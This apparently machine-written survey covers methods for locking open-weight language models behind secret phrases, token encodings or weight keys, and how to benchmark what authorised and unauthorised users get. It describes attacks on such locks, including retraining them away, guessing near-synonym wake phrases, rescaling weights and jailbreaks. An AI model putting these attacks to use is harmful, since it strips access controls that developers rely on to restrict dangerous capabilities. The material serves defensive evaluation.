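# Locking an open-weight language model to a restricted interface: methods and their benchmark costs

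## What the defence protects, from whom, and where the secret can sit

An open-weight model is a language model whose parameter file anyone can download, run and modify. A lock is any change to a model, or to the text it receives, that makes full performance depend on a secret, called the key. Authorised users, who hold the key or have been given access, get the model's full ability through a restricted interface such as a secret phrase, a keyed encoder or a server. Unauthorised users get weak answers or refusals. Researchers have built locks in several ways and for largely unrelated purposes, so two locks with similar descriptions can protect quite different things.

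### Tokens, weights and fine-tuning

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens (whole words, pieces of words, digits, punctuation marks) and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries. The model's first layer is a table with one row per token number. Each row is a list of perhaps a few thousand values, called the token's embedding. Training tends to give related tokens, such as "16" and "17", similar embeddings. The later layers operate on these embeddings, and the last layer assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

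The numbering of the vocabulary is arbitrary. If someone changes it and reorders the rows of the embedding and output tables to match, the model computes exactly what it did before. Several of the locks described later depend on this.

Weights are the values, usually billions of them, in a model's embedding table and the layers above it. Anyone who has the weights and a description of the architecture can run the model. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller set of examples, which adjusts the weights for a new task or style. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to fine-tune a model while training far fewer values. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W to give W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 values to train instead of 16.8 million. Defenders can install a lock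 this way, but attackers can also use LoRA to remove it. The adapter is a small separate file, so one party can keep it private while the base model stays public. *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes such an arrangement, in which only the client holds the adapter and a server does the heavy computation with the public base model.

A fine-tuning API trains a model on a customer's uploaded examples without giving out the weights. In OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the customer uploads a file of prompts paired with the desired outputs and starts a training job. The customer picks the base model and the training method, and can also set the batch size, the number of passes through the data and a multiplier on the learning rate, but little else. The customer cannot edit the tokenizer or reorder the embedding table, so a lock installed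 through such a service has to consist entirely of text in the training examples.

OpenAI has also closed its fine-tuning platform to new users, and it lists January 6, 2027 as the date when it will restrict the creation of self-serve training jobs. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. A lock that needs a training run for every new key will therefore need another provider, or an open-weight model on the customer's own hardware.

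### The case for something between open and closed

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) points out that a provider that serves a model only through an API can filter inputs, change outputs or swap the model without asking its users. Those users cannot verify what the model does or keep their data on their own machines, so a hospital that wants to run a diagnostic model on patient records without sending them anywhere cannot use such a service. Publishing the weights lets the hospital run the model itself, but the developer then has no say over use, cannot enforce safety rules and has no obvious way to get paid.

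*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also stresses that nobody can recall weights once they are published, and that users can strip the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning at little cost. Licence terms do not help much. Meta's open-weight models allegedly ended up in Chinese military work that their licence prohibited. Companies also have no common standard for release, so one can publish a model that another would judge too dangerous. Özcan and colleagues want tiered release, in which a model becomes more open as evidence of its safety accumulates.

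Their tiers concern decisions about whole models. A lock would apply tiers within a single model, so that the same file gives a stranger one level of ability and a vetted laboratory another. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, saying that both existing options are poor. Suppressing a capability before release takes it away from every user because of a few, and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) may bring it back anyway. Offering the model only through a closed service rules out open release.

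*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) distinguishes authorised steering, where builders get the behaviour they intend, from unauthorised steering, where attackers get behaviour the builders meant to prevent. Much the same techniques serve both, and the only widely deployed way to keep one without the other is to withhold the weights. Releasing locked weights is a middle way, but it works only as long as the lock holds. If an attacker breaks the lock a month after publication, the developer has made an ordinary open release and cannot undo it.

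### Three aims that papers often merge

The most common aim is to protect commercial value. A company has paid for data and training and wants only its own staff or paying customers to benefit. *Identity Lock* (Su, Gao et al., 2025) starts from a scenario in which an organisation uploads a private dataset to a fine-tuning API, deploys the resulting model inside its products, and worries that a disgruntled employee or an intruder will get hold of the API credential. A breakable lock is enough for this purpose if it makes theft more expensive or more troublesome than buying a licence.

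Restricting dangerous capabilities is much harder than locking a model for commercial reasons. El Feghali and colleagues give advanced virology research as an example of what a developer might reserve for authorised users. The public version has to stay good at nearly everything else, whereas a commercial lock can ruin the whole model for people without the key. One successful attack may also be enough, since whoever unlocks the model can post the result for everybody.

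The third aim is to hide a customer's text from the service provider. The customer holds the key, and the provider is the adversary. In *AlienLM* (Kim and Kang, 2026), the client rewrites every prompt with a secret substitution before sending it, so the provider's logs contain only encoded text. *SentinelLMs* (2023) also encrypts inputs for private inference. The customer in these schemes wants to stop strangers from reading the traffic, but may not care whether they can use the model.

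Protecting privacy and denying access require different evidence. A privacy experiment measures how much plaintext an observer recovers, and a low result doesn't show that the model is useless without the key. Kim and Kang train on encoded prompts and answers with the ordinary next-token objective, which doesn't penalise good answers to plain English. A developer who wants to deny access needs to separately measure how well the tuned model performs on ordinary text.

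Still, a single secret encoding can protect commercial value and hide text at once, and the clearest demonstration comes from images. A vision transformer, the image counterpart of a language model, cuts a picture into patches, flattens each patch into a row of pixel values x and multiplies it by an embedding matrix E. Kiya, Iijima and colleagues (2022), in *Image and Model Transformation with Secret Key for Vision Transformer*, shuffle the pixels of every patch with a secret permutation P and shuffle the rows of E to match. The two operations cancel:

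(xP)(PᵀE) = xE

The client can send scrambled pictures to a provider that has neither the key nor the originals, and the altered model is accurate only on pictures scrambled with the right key. *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (Kiya, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2022) lists privacy-preserving learning and protection of models from unauthorised access as two applications of the same family of transformations. For text, the client secretly renumbers tokens instead of scrambling pixels. This hides what the client wrote, and it also shuts out people without the key, provided the model fails on the ordinary numbering.

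### Four attackers

A claim that a lock is secure means little without a statement of what the attacker holds.

| Attacker | What the attacker holds | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Query-only | The ability to send prompts and read replies | A member of the public using a chatbot |
| Leaked-credential | A working API credential for someone else's customised model | A former employee |
| Weight-holding | The full parameter file and architecture, without the key | Anyone who downloads an open-weight model |
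| Weight-and-data | The same, plus examples of the task the lock protects | A competitor or a specialist in the field |

The query-only attacker can guess phrases and try jailbreaks, subject to any rate limits and monitoring the provider imposes. A leaked credential allows the same attacks on a model that was never meant for outsiders. Su and colleagues assume that the query-only attacker knows some prompt-based protection exists, but not the exact words or the private training data.

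An attacker who has the weights can do far more. They can read every value, test guesses offline without limits or logging, remove parts of the model and retrain the rest. Examples of the task make the retraining effective. An open-weight release implies at least this attacker, and in practice a developer should assume the attacker also has task examples, because examples of most tasks are public or another model can write them. Cheng and colleagues' definition assumes an attacker who has every parameter and can also collect some authorised answers. Good results against a leaked credential are therefore weak evidence that a lock will hold on published weights.

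Privacy schemes consider somewhat different levels of attacker access, because the attacker there wants to read the text. Kim and Kang test an observer who sees only encoded text, one who also has a limited number of matching plain and encoded passages, and one who has the adapted weights but not the key. A provider running an open-weight model for a customer starts in that last position. Kim and Kang exclude anyone who can feed chosen text to the encoder, because that person can enumerate the mapping. This exclusion is reasonable for a customer guarding its own prompts, but not for a company that gives the same encoder to a thousand paying users, any of whom could build the dictionary and pass it on.

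### Where the key can sit

The simplest place to put the secret is the prompt. The user opens with a secret phrase, such as Su and colleagues' "Hey! SylphicMind!", and the model refuses requests that lack it.

The key can instead be an input encoding, a secret, reversible rewriting of the text before the model reads it. In a toy example from Kim and Kang, "come" is swapped with "world" and "here" with "cup", so the model receives "come here" as "world cup". Swapping tokens in pairs across the whole vocabulary gives a token bijection, which maps every token to exactly one other. The user's software encodes each prompt and decodes each reply.

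A weight key rearranges the model and leaves the text unchanged. The published file runs as an ordinary public model. Before running it, an authorised user applies a secret list of swaps that exchange specified parts of the network between layers, as in El Feghali and colleagues' tiered models. Withholding an adapter is similar, but the secret is a set of trained weights, which the developer must deliver safely to each authorised user.

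Finally, the secret can stay on a server. A developer might publish all but a few layers of a model and compute the missing ones on its own machine for approved accounts. The model then stops working without a connection, which removes part of the reason for self-hosting. But the developer can cut off one user without affecting the others, which is hard to do once many people share the same phrase or permutation.

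A plain access check can work on a server but not in a published model. Cheng and colleagues consider a wrapper that runs the model only if given a valid digital signature. An attacker with the file can find that branch in the code, delete it and have the original model. Authorisation on published weights therefore has to be part of the model's computation, so that removing it damages the model.

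### Fine-tuning resistance, and what the attacker may know

A lock determines what a model does as shipped, while resistance to fine-tuning determines how hard that behaviour is to change. A model can refuse every request that lacks the key and still lose this restriction after an afternoon of retraining. Conversely, DLR-Lock, introduced by Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, lets anyone run the model at close to full quality and makes only its retraining expensive. They call this "model locking", which can be confusing because ordinary users need no key. They list portability, inspection, reuse as a starting point and fine-tuning as benefits of open weights. Their method restricts only fine-tuning, for harmless users as much as for attackers.

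Sakamoto and colleagues also hold their defence to Kerckhoffs's principle, an 1883 rule of cryptography that a defence should work even when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. That assumption is nearly true for published weights, since the attacker can inspect the file and read the paper that explains the method.

A defence can easily fail even when its secret stays hidden. Many networks contain two weight matrices, W₁ and W₂, with a function called ReLU between them that keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Dividing W₁ by a large secret number a and multiplying W₂ by the same number leaves the output unchanged but makes the network awkward to train. An attacker who knows the trick can compare the sizes of the two matrices and rescale them to remove the imbalance, without knowing a.

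Wake words built from a template are also weak under this principle. If the attacker knows that the phrase is a greeting plus the model's name, few candidates remain. A large number of possible keys doesn't by itself make a lock secure. A token bijection over 100,000 tokens has far more keys than a letter-substitution cipher, which has about 4 × 10²⁶, but hobbyists solve letter-substitution ciphers by hand by counting letters. An attacker who retrains the model doesn't need to find the key at all. Sakamoto and colleagues therefore limit their claims to attackers whose budget is far below the cost of pretraining a comparable model or distilling one from the locked model's outputs, because no lock can stop someone who can pay for a replacement.

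## How to measure what authorised users lose and what others are denied

A developer might report that a locked model keeps 85% of its performance. A buyer can't tell from that figure alone whether the loss comes from the lock or from the training that installed it, how well the model works for an unauthorised user, or how much performance an attacker could recover. Answering those questions takes six scores from the same test, with the same prompts and scoring. The values below are for an invented test with four options per question.

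| Symbol | Measurement | Example (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| U | Unmodified baseline: the original model on ordinary text | 65 |
| T | Tuned baseline: the same model, fine-tuned on the same data without a lock | 62 |
| K | The locked model with the key | 55 |
| N | The locked model without the key | 30 |
| A | The locked model without the key, after an attack of stated budget | 50 |
| c | Chance: the score from guessing | 25 |

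The authorised loss is what a key holder gives up compared with the original model:

U − K = 65 − 55 = 10 points

The tuned baseline splits this loss into two parts:

(U − T) + (T − K) = 3 + 7

Fine-tuning on new data lowered the benchmark score by 3 points and would have done so without any lock. The lock lowered it by another 7. For a company that wanted a customised model anyway, only those 7 points count as a loss from the lock. If the training was only meant to teach the model an encoding, all 10 count.

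Retention expresses the same result as a share. Raw retention is K / U, here 55/65 or 85%. It flatters a lock, because a model that has lost all its ability still gets a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. Chance-corrected retention subtracts the guessing score from both numbers:

(K − c) / (U − c) = (55 − 25) / (65 − 25) = 75%

Correcting for guessing can greatly lower the measured retention. Kim and Kang gave encoded text to a Llama 3 8B model with no training in the encoding, and it averaged 24.8 over seven benchmarks, 38% of the original model's average. Guessing would average about 24.7 on the same benchmarks, so the corrected retention was close to zero.

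The denial gap is the advantage that the key confers, and the recovery rate is the share of that gap that an attacker closes without it:

K − N = 55 − 30 = 25 points

(A − N) / (K − N) = (50 − 30) / (55 − 30) = 80%

A recovery rate can exceed 100%. If the attacker's retraining brought the example model up to the tuned baseline of 62, the rate would be 128%, and the attacker would have a better model than the paying customer. The rate also means little unless it is reported with the number of training examples, the number of steps and the computing time the attacker used. A lock that can be broken with fifty examples is much weaker than one that takes a million, and some researchers use the resources an attack requires as the main measure of a lock.

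The evaluator also needs to define "without the key". For a secret phrase, it means leaving the phrase out. For an input encoding, it should mean giving the adapted model ordinary text, and ideally also text encoded with a wrong key. Kim and Kang instead gave encoded text to the original Llama model, which hadn't been trained on the encoding. Their test shows that the model needs training to read the encoding, but it doesn't measure what users without the key are denied.

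### How much of a difference is noise

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited set of questions, and another set of equal difficulty would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error beside each score. For n independent questions marked right or wrong, and an accuracy p, the formula is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score.

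If the invented test has 1,172 questions, the standard error is 1.4 points for the score of 65 and 1.5 points for the score of 55. The standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, or 2.0 points. The authorised loss is 10 points, with a 95% margin of error of 3.9 points, so the lock and its training almost certainly did some harm. The 3-point drop from tuning has the same margin and could be zero.

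Both models answered the same questions, though, and many of the same ones were probably hard for both. Miller advises computing the difference question by question, which removes much of the shared variation. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error on the 3-point loss from tuning shrinks to about 2.8 points, slightly less than the loss itself. In one of Miller's examples, with plausible but invented parameters, a test needs about 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference four times out of five.

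The simple formula underestimates the standard error when questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage. Miller found that correcting for this could triple the standard error. The formula also ignores variation between training runs. A different key or random seed produces a different model, so a careful study repeats the whole procedure. Kim and Kang repeated it with five keys, and the average scores had a standard deviation of 0.44 points.

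Recovery rates are especially unreliable because they divide one noisy difference by another. If the denial gap is 4 points, with a margin of error of 4, a recovery rate computed from it is meaningless.

### What the usual benchmarks test

Papers on locks tend to borrow general-purpose benchmarks. The last column below applies the formula to a score of 60%.

| Benchmark | Task | Chance (%) | Questions | 95% margin (points) |
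|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects, four options | 25 | 14,079 | ±0.8 |
| ARC-Easy | School science, usually four options | about 25 | 2,376 | ±2.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science, usually four options | about 25 | 1,172 | ±2.8 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the likeliest continuation, four options | 25 | about 10,000 | ±1.0 |
| WinoGrande | Filling a blank with one of two candidates | 50 | 1,267 | ±2.7 |
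| TruthfulQA | Picking the true answer where people often err | 22.6 | 817 | ±3.4 |
| GSM8K | Solving word problems in writing | about 0 | about 1,000 | ±3.0 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | about 0 | 164 | ±7.5 |

MMLU and ARC mostly test knowledge. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) collected practice questions on subjects from elementary mathematics to law. It compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens A, B, C and D, and counts the most probable as the model's answer. This method can mislead when a lock works by making the model refuse requests. A model might refuse every request in its written output and still assign the correct letter the highest of the four probabilities. Its score without the key would then look undamaged, even though users without the key would get no answers.

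ARC consists of science questions for pupils in grades 3 to 9. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018), Clark, Cowhey and colleagues put a question in the Challenge set if both a search program and a word-association program got it wrong. An input encoding can lower ARC and MMLU scores by making it harder for the model to connect the encoded terms with facts it learned in plain English.

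HellaSwag depends more on ordinary wording. In one example from *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), a woman sits at a piano, and the correct ending has her setting her fingers on the keys. A program wrote the wrong endings, and a series of other models selected those that were hardest to detect. Evaluators usually compare the probabilities the model assigns to whole endings, so an encoding that makes the model worse at predicting normal phrasing can lower the score even if the model retains its factual knowledge.

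WinoGrande tests whether a model can resolve reference by choosing which of two people or things belongs in a blank. *WinoWhat* (2025) notes that the test labels aren't public, so researchers commonly report results on the 1,267 validation questions. Raw retention is particularly misleading here because chance is 50. A model that falls from 74 to 62 keeps 84% of its raw score but only half of its advantage over guessing.

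TruthfulQA is harder to interpret. *TruthfulQA* (2021) describes questions written to elicit common misconceptions, in multiple-choice and written-answer forms. In the multiple-choice version called MC1, questions have 2 to 13 options, and *Scaling Language Models* (2021) puts the guessing score at 22.6%. Scores on the two forms can move in opposite directions. *ACE-Compression* (2026) reports that when Llama 3.1 8B was compressed by removing weights, MC1 accuracy fell from 40% to 29% while an automatic score for the written answers rose. The written score measures similarity to reference answers, so a lock that changes the model's style could raise it without making the model more truthful.

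GSM8K problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) reports that a model's written solution rarely recovers from an error, so an encoding that makes the model misread one number can ruin the whole answer. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to write only the final answer, accuracy dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%. A developer who uses short replies to train a lock into a model could cause a similar drop even if the model's arithmetic ability is intact.

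HumanEval contains hand-written programming problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) counts a program as correct if it passes a set of unit tests, and defines pass@k as the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts. One wrong symbol can stop a program from running, so code is a severe test of a model that has to write in a secret encoding. The original tests are lenient. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added more tests, and nearly all pass rates fell.

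### Why generated answers can suffer more than multiple choice

In a multiple-choice test, the right answer only has to score higher than the other options. When the model writes its own answer, the right token usually has to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary at each step, so small losses of reliability add up. If an answer has 200 tokens, errors are independent and any error spoils the answer, a model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time succeeds on 82% of answers. At 99.5% per token, it succeeds on 37%.

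Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, measured how answer format affects the accuracy models lose through pruning, which removes weights to save memory. They put the same questions to Qwen3-8B in different formats. After pruning, the model lost 21% of the accuracy it could lose when it wrote its own answer, but only 5% when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to four options. When the pruned model still picked the right option but no longer wrote it, the first token of the right answer had typically dropped to third or fourth most likely.

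The pattern was seen in pruned models rather than locked ones, and among the Qwen3 models, only those with 8 and 14 billion parameters clearly showed it. But a model that has only partly learned an encoding could plausibly fail in the same way.

An outsider may be able to extract more from a locked model than one attempt per question suggests. For 30% of the questions that the pruned model missed on its first choice, at least one of ten sampled answers was correct. A single example in the prompt cut the pruned model's deficit in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5. Evaluators should therefore try repeated sampling and a few example answers before reporting a locked model's score without the key.

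Scores on generated answers don't always fall more than scores on multiple-choice questions. Kim and Kang trained Qwen 2.5 14B on encoded text that included 150,000 reasoning examples. The trained model scored 8 points higher than the original on GSM8K, which requires generated answers, and 13 points lower on MMLU, which is multiple choice.

An average hides such differences. If six multiple-choice tests lose 2 points each and GSM8K loses 30, the average loss is only 6 points, but the model has become useless for many calculations. Even one test's accuracy can hide changes. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that compressed models with nearly unchanged accuracy got some questions wrong that they had previously got right, and vice versa, and were significantly worse at free-form writing. A study of a lock should therefore report each benchmark separately,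 along with the share of answers that changed.

### What the tests can still show

Most of these benchmarks are old, and several no longer separate the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the spread in scores among the top five models on 60 benchmarks with the expected statistical error. They rated 29 benchmarks as highly saturated, meaning that the top scores are too close to rank the models reliably, and TruthfulQA as moderately saturated. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), several frontier models now score above 90% on MMLU, compared with the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for human experts. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 don't report MMLU scores.

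Saturation is less of a problem for experiments on small models. Kim and Kang's unmodified models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 67 to 74 on MMLU and 73 to 76 on GSM8K. These scores leave plenty of room to measure a loss, and the experiments compare two versions of one model rather than different models with similar scores.

It is riskier to assume that a much stronger model would lose the same amount. If MMLU is easy for a model, the model could lose considerable ability before its score fell, so a 1-point loss wouldn't prove that the lock did little damage. However, a larger model might learn an encoding better. A developer who wants to lock a current model needs results from that model on harder tests. Recent reports on frontier models tend to use GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which contains very difficult expert questions.

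Old benchmarks also leak into training data. A model may have memorised a question in plain English but fail to recognise it in a secret encoding. Part of the measured loss would then come from failing to recall memorised answers, which wouldn't matter to authorised users.

### Reporting faults and how to spot them

The first result to look for is the tuned baseline, which is the same model fine-tuned on the same examples in ordinary text. Kim and Kang's "Oracle" is the original model without fine-tuning, so their losses mix the effects of training and encoding. When a locked model beats its original, as theirs did on GSM8K, the training data probably taught it something useful. Without the tuned baseline, nobody can tell how much that benefit offset the loss from encoding.

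A multiple-choice score far below chance usually means that the evaluator has counted refusals or unreadable answers as mistakes, because a model that had only lost its knowledge would score about as well as guessing. A model that refuses may still have the ability, so a paper should report the refusal rate separately and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options. Su and colleagues' pass rate for their secret-phrase lock is the share of requests that the model answers instead of refusing, so it measures access rather than skill.

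A percentage loss is ambiguous unless its base is stated. A fall from 65 to 55 is a loss of 10 points, or 15%, but "a 10% loss" from 65 could mean a score of 55 or 58.5. Recalculating every figure from the raw scores is safest, because papers also use different names for their measures. Kim and Kang's "recovery ratio", for example, is raw retention for authorised users and does not measure what an attacker recovers.

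Some evaluations cover only the task that the lock protects. If a paper on a medical lock reports scores only on medical questions, readers can't tell whether key holders have lost the ability to write code. For a lock on a dangerous capability, the paper also needs scores on unrelated tests run without the key. Those scores should stay high.

Many papers report scores to two decimal places with no confidence interval, though readers can estimate one from the accuracy and the number of questions. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking weren't statistically significant. On HumanEval, two locked models that score around 60% would have to differ by more than 10 points for an unpaired comparison to find a statistically significant difference.

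## Locking a model with a secret phrase

The simplest way to add a password is to write the rule into the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions that precede the user's message, but this is unreliable. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) gives an example in which the instructions told GPT-4o to reveal a fact only to users who gave the phrase "BlueMarineShores", and included a demonstration of the correct behaviour. GPT-4o refused a user who gave the right phrase. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also delete the system prompt. A secret-phrase lock therefore uses training to make the model's behaviour depend on the phrase.

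### Training the phrase into the model

Identity Lock, the method of Su and colleagues, needs only an edited training file, so it works through a fine-tuning API. The company starts with a private dataset of prompts and good answers, and takes four steps:

1. It creates a wake phrase by putting the model's name into a template, as in "Hey! SylphicMind!".
2. It picks 90% of the examples at random and puts the phrase in front of each prompt. The answers stay the same.
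3. In the other 10%, it leaves the prompt alone and replaces the answer with "Sorry, I don't know."
4. It fine-tunes the model on both sets together.

No training example pairs an original prompt with its original answer, because that would teach the model to answer prompts that lack the phrase. The procedure resembles a backdoor attack, in which someone poisons the training data so that a hidden trigger makes the model misbehave, except that here the trigger makes the model behave well.

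Training minimises a loss with two parts. If t is the phrase, x a prompt, y its answer and f the model, the loss is

average of L(f(t + x), y) over the locked examples + average of L(f(x), refusal) over the refusal examples

where L is the ordinary next-token loss, which is high when the model gives the target text a low probability. The formula gives the two tasks equal weight. In the actual procedure, however, each training batch comes from the mixed file, so the nine-to-one split determines how much each task counts.

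Su and colleagues call this split "separate". Its drawback is that the model is never trained on the correct answers to a tenth of the examples. Their "overlap" strategy puts the phrase on every example and then adds second copies of some prompts with refusals. From 10,000 examples, the separate strategy produces 9,000 locked examples and 1,000 refusals, while overlap produces 10,000 and 1,000. The published pseudocode swaps the two labels. One of its branches also puts the phrase after the prompt instead of before it, which matters because the phrase works only in the position it had during training.

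### What key holders lose

Su and colleagues used the separate strategy on six open-weight models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. They compared each locked model with its tuned baseline, so the differences below are due to the lock alone. XieZhi is a large set of multiple-choice questions from 516 disciplines, and MMCU is a Chinese test covering medicine, law, psychology and education.

| Model | XieZhi average, tuned baseline → locked with phrase (%) | Change | MMCU average, tuned baseline → locked with phrase (%) | Change |
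|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.64 → 68.47 | −1.17 | 44.20 → 47.20 | +3.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.90 → 49.68 | −3.22 | 37.30 → 34.36 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2-7B | 75.60 → 78.04 | +2.44 | 82.22 → 75.02 | −7.20 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 67.47 → 67.31 | −0.16 | 43.89 → 41.60 | −2.29 |
| GLM-4-9B | 81.98 → 82.13 | +0.15 | 56.53 → 58.91 | +2.38 |
| Llama-2-13B | 62.13 → 61.54 | −0.59 | 24.23 → 21.51 | −2.72 |

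Most of the changes are under 4 points, and several are gains. Su and colleagues give one score per model with no margin of error, so it is hard to know how many of these changes would appear again in a second training run.

Some losses were much larger than the averages. Qwen2's drop on MMCU comes mostly from law, where its accuracy fell from 80.5% to 59.5%. Mistral's accuracy fell from 50.74% to 36.25% on a XieZhi subset of interdisciplinary questions in English. Part of that loss came from refusals, because Mistral answered only 84% of these questions even when given the phrase. If the refused questions were of average difficulty, refusals account for about 8 of the 14.5 lost points, and lower accuracy on the questions it answered accounts for the rest.

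Two details in the write-up are doubtful. Su and colleagues say that Llama-2-13B had the most substantial drop on MMCU, but Qwen2 lost far more points. Llama-2-13B's drop was larger only in relative terms (11% against 9%), and its score started near the level of guessing among four options, so it had little room to fall. ChatGLM3's subject scores are also odd. Its accuracy supposedly fell from 56.6% to 23.0% in education but rose from 31.1% to 54.2% in law. Most likely, someone swapped two numbers.

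Su and colleagues also locked GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's API. Its accuracy on the English interdisciplinary subset rose from 70% to 77%. All the figures for this test are whole percentages, which suggests that it had only about 100 questions. Treating the two scores as independent, the margin of error on the 7-point difference is about 12 points, so the result doesn't show that locking improves a model.

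GPT-4o graded the models' written answers from 1 to 5. On two sets of medical dialogues, the lock changed the open-weight models' average grades by less than 0.1. The effect was larger on TruthfulQA, where Mistral's average fell from 3.72 to 3.02 and Llama-2-13B's rose from 3.23 to 3.48.

All of these tests use the same kind of question as the training data, so they don't measure what the lock did to the models' other abilities.

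### What the model still answers without the phrase

Su and colleagues define a pass as a correct answer, but their pass rate evidently counts every reply that isn't a refusal, because on one subset the unlocked Llama-3.1-8B has a pass rate of 100% and an accuracy of 64%.

On XieZhi, five of the six open-weight models answered fewer than 1% of prompts without the phrase. On MMCU, Mistral answered 31% of the psychology questions without it, and GLM-4-9B answered 30% of the psychology questions and 26% of the medical ones. Nothing in the training recipe explains why these two models answered so often when Llama-2-13B refused everything.

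GPT-4o mini refused 99% of XieZhi questions without the phrase but answered 19.45% of the prompts in one set of medical dialogues, so an intruder with a leaked credential could get some medical answers without guessing the phrase. No open-weight model answered more than 0.55% of the same set. Su and colleagues designed the lock for companies that tune a model through a commercial API, and GPT-4o mini was the only model they tuned that way, so those companies can't count on the near-zero rates of the other models.

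### Guessing the phrase

To test whether a secret word could be guessed, Su and colleagues locked Llama-3.1-8B with the dictionary word "Vivid" and tried other words. "Bright", "Lively" and "Vibrant" each unlocked the model for at least 99.8% of prompts. The model also answered 33% of prompts that began with the unrelated word "Spark", 17% of those that began with "Echo", and 3.5% of those that began with a string of random characters.

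The coined key "SylphicMind" was harder to guess. Random words and characters never unlocked the model, and "AiryIntellect" and "SpiritConsciousness" worked on 0.19% of prompts. But "EtherealMind" worked on 99.81%, possibly because it is the only one of these guesses that shares the word "Mind" with the key.

The experiment measures how close a guess has to be to the wake word, not how likely an attacker is to find it, because Su and colleagues got the synonyms by telling another model the wake word and asking for the three closest terms. For "Vivid", the guess did not have to be close at all. The training data probably explains this. The refusal examples all have no phrase rather than a wrong one, so the model can do well in training by learning to answer whenever a prompt starts with a suitable-sounding word. An obvious remedy, which Su and colleagues don't try, would be to add refusal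 examples that begin with similar but wrong phrases.

In the same test, leaked answers were about as accurate as authorised ones. With "Echo" in front, the model answered 17.29% of the questions and got 10.97% of all the questions right, so 63% of its answers were correct. With "Bright", it answered nearly every question and got 61% right. The lock affects whether the model answers but doesn't seem to affect the accuracy of the answers it gives. An attacker who can try many words on each question might therefore recover much of the model's full performance.

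Su and colleagues point out that repeatedly guessing the phrase would produce many refusals, which a provider could notice. This doesn't protect a downloaded model, because the provider can't see the refusals when someone else runs it.

### Locking one subject instead of the whole model

Identity Lock restricts access to the whole customised model. Tang and colleagues (2024) do the same with what they call a key prompt. According to El Feghali and colleagues' summary, the model refuses every instruction that comes without the key prompt. Neither lock suits a developer who wants the public to be able to use most of the model.

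*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) locks only selected knowledge. The model answers questions on ordinary subjects for anyone, but refuses questions on the protected subject unless the key is in the system prompt. The key is ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, so it reads as gibberish in several languages. Its position matters here too. When Liu and colleagues put the key in the user's message, the trained model treated it as part of the question and tried to translate it.

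They train the lock with direct preference optimisation, a method that shows the model a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. For a protected question x with the key k, the loss is

−log σ( β [ log f(y₊ | k, x) / f₀(y₊ | k, x) − log f(y₋ | k, x) / f₀(y₋ | k, x) ] )

Here y₊ is the detailed answer, y₋ is a refusal, f is the model in training and f₀ is a frozen copy made before this training. The loss falls as f makes the detailed answer more likely, and the refusal less likely, than f₀ does. The function σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. Without the key, y₊ is the refusal and y₋ is the detailed answer. For ordinary questions, the model learns to prefer the detailed answer with or without the key.

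Liu and colleagues tried this on two kinds of knowledge. One was medicine, with about 7,300 questions that patients had put to doctors online. The other was a set of facts about invented authors, which they first taught to the models so that they knew exactly where the knowledge came from. Unlike Su and colleagues, they report both baselines and general benchmarks. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

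| Version of Llama 3 8B | MMLU (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified baseline | 65.2 | 83.1 |
| Medical tuned baseline | 64.3 | 82.6 |
| Medical lock, with key | 63.9 | 82.3 |
| Medical lock, without key | 63.9 | 82.1 |
| Invented authors, tuned baseline | 62.7 | 79.5 |
| Invented authors lock, with key | 61.5 | 80.1 |
| Invented authors lock, without key | 61.3 | 79.7 |

The lock itself appears to reduce performance very little for users who have the secret phrase. With the phrase, the medical model loses 1.3 points on MMLU, of which ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 0.9. The model trained on invented authors loses 3.7 points, of which fine-tuning accounts for 2.5. Users with the phrase also keep the benefit of the medical training. GPT-4 scored the answers they received at 92.5, compared with 91.8 for the tuned baseline and 81.2 for the original model.

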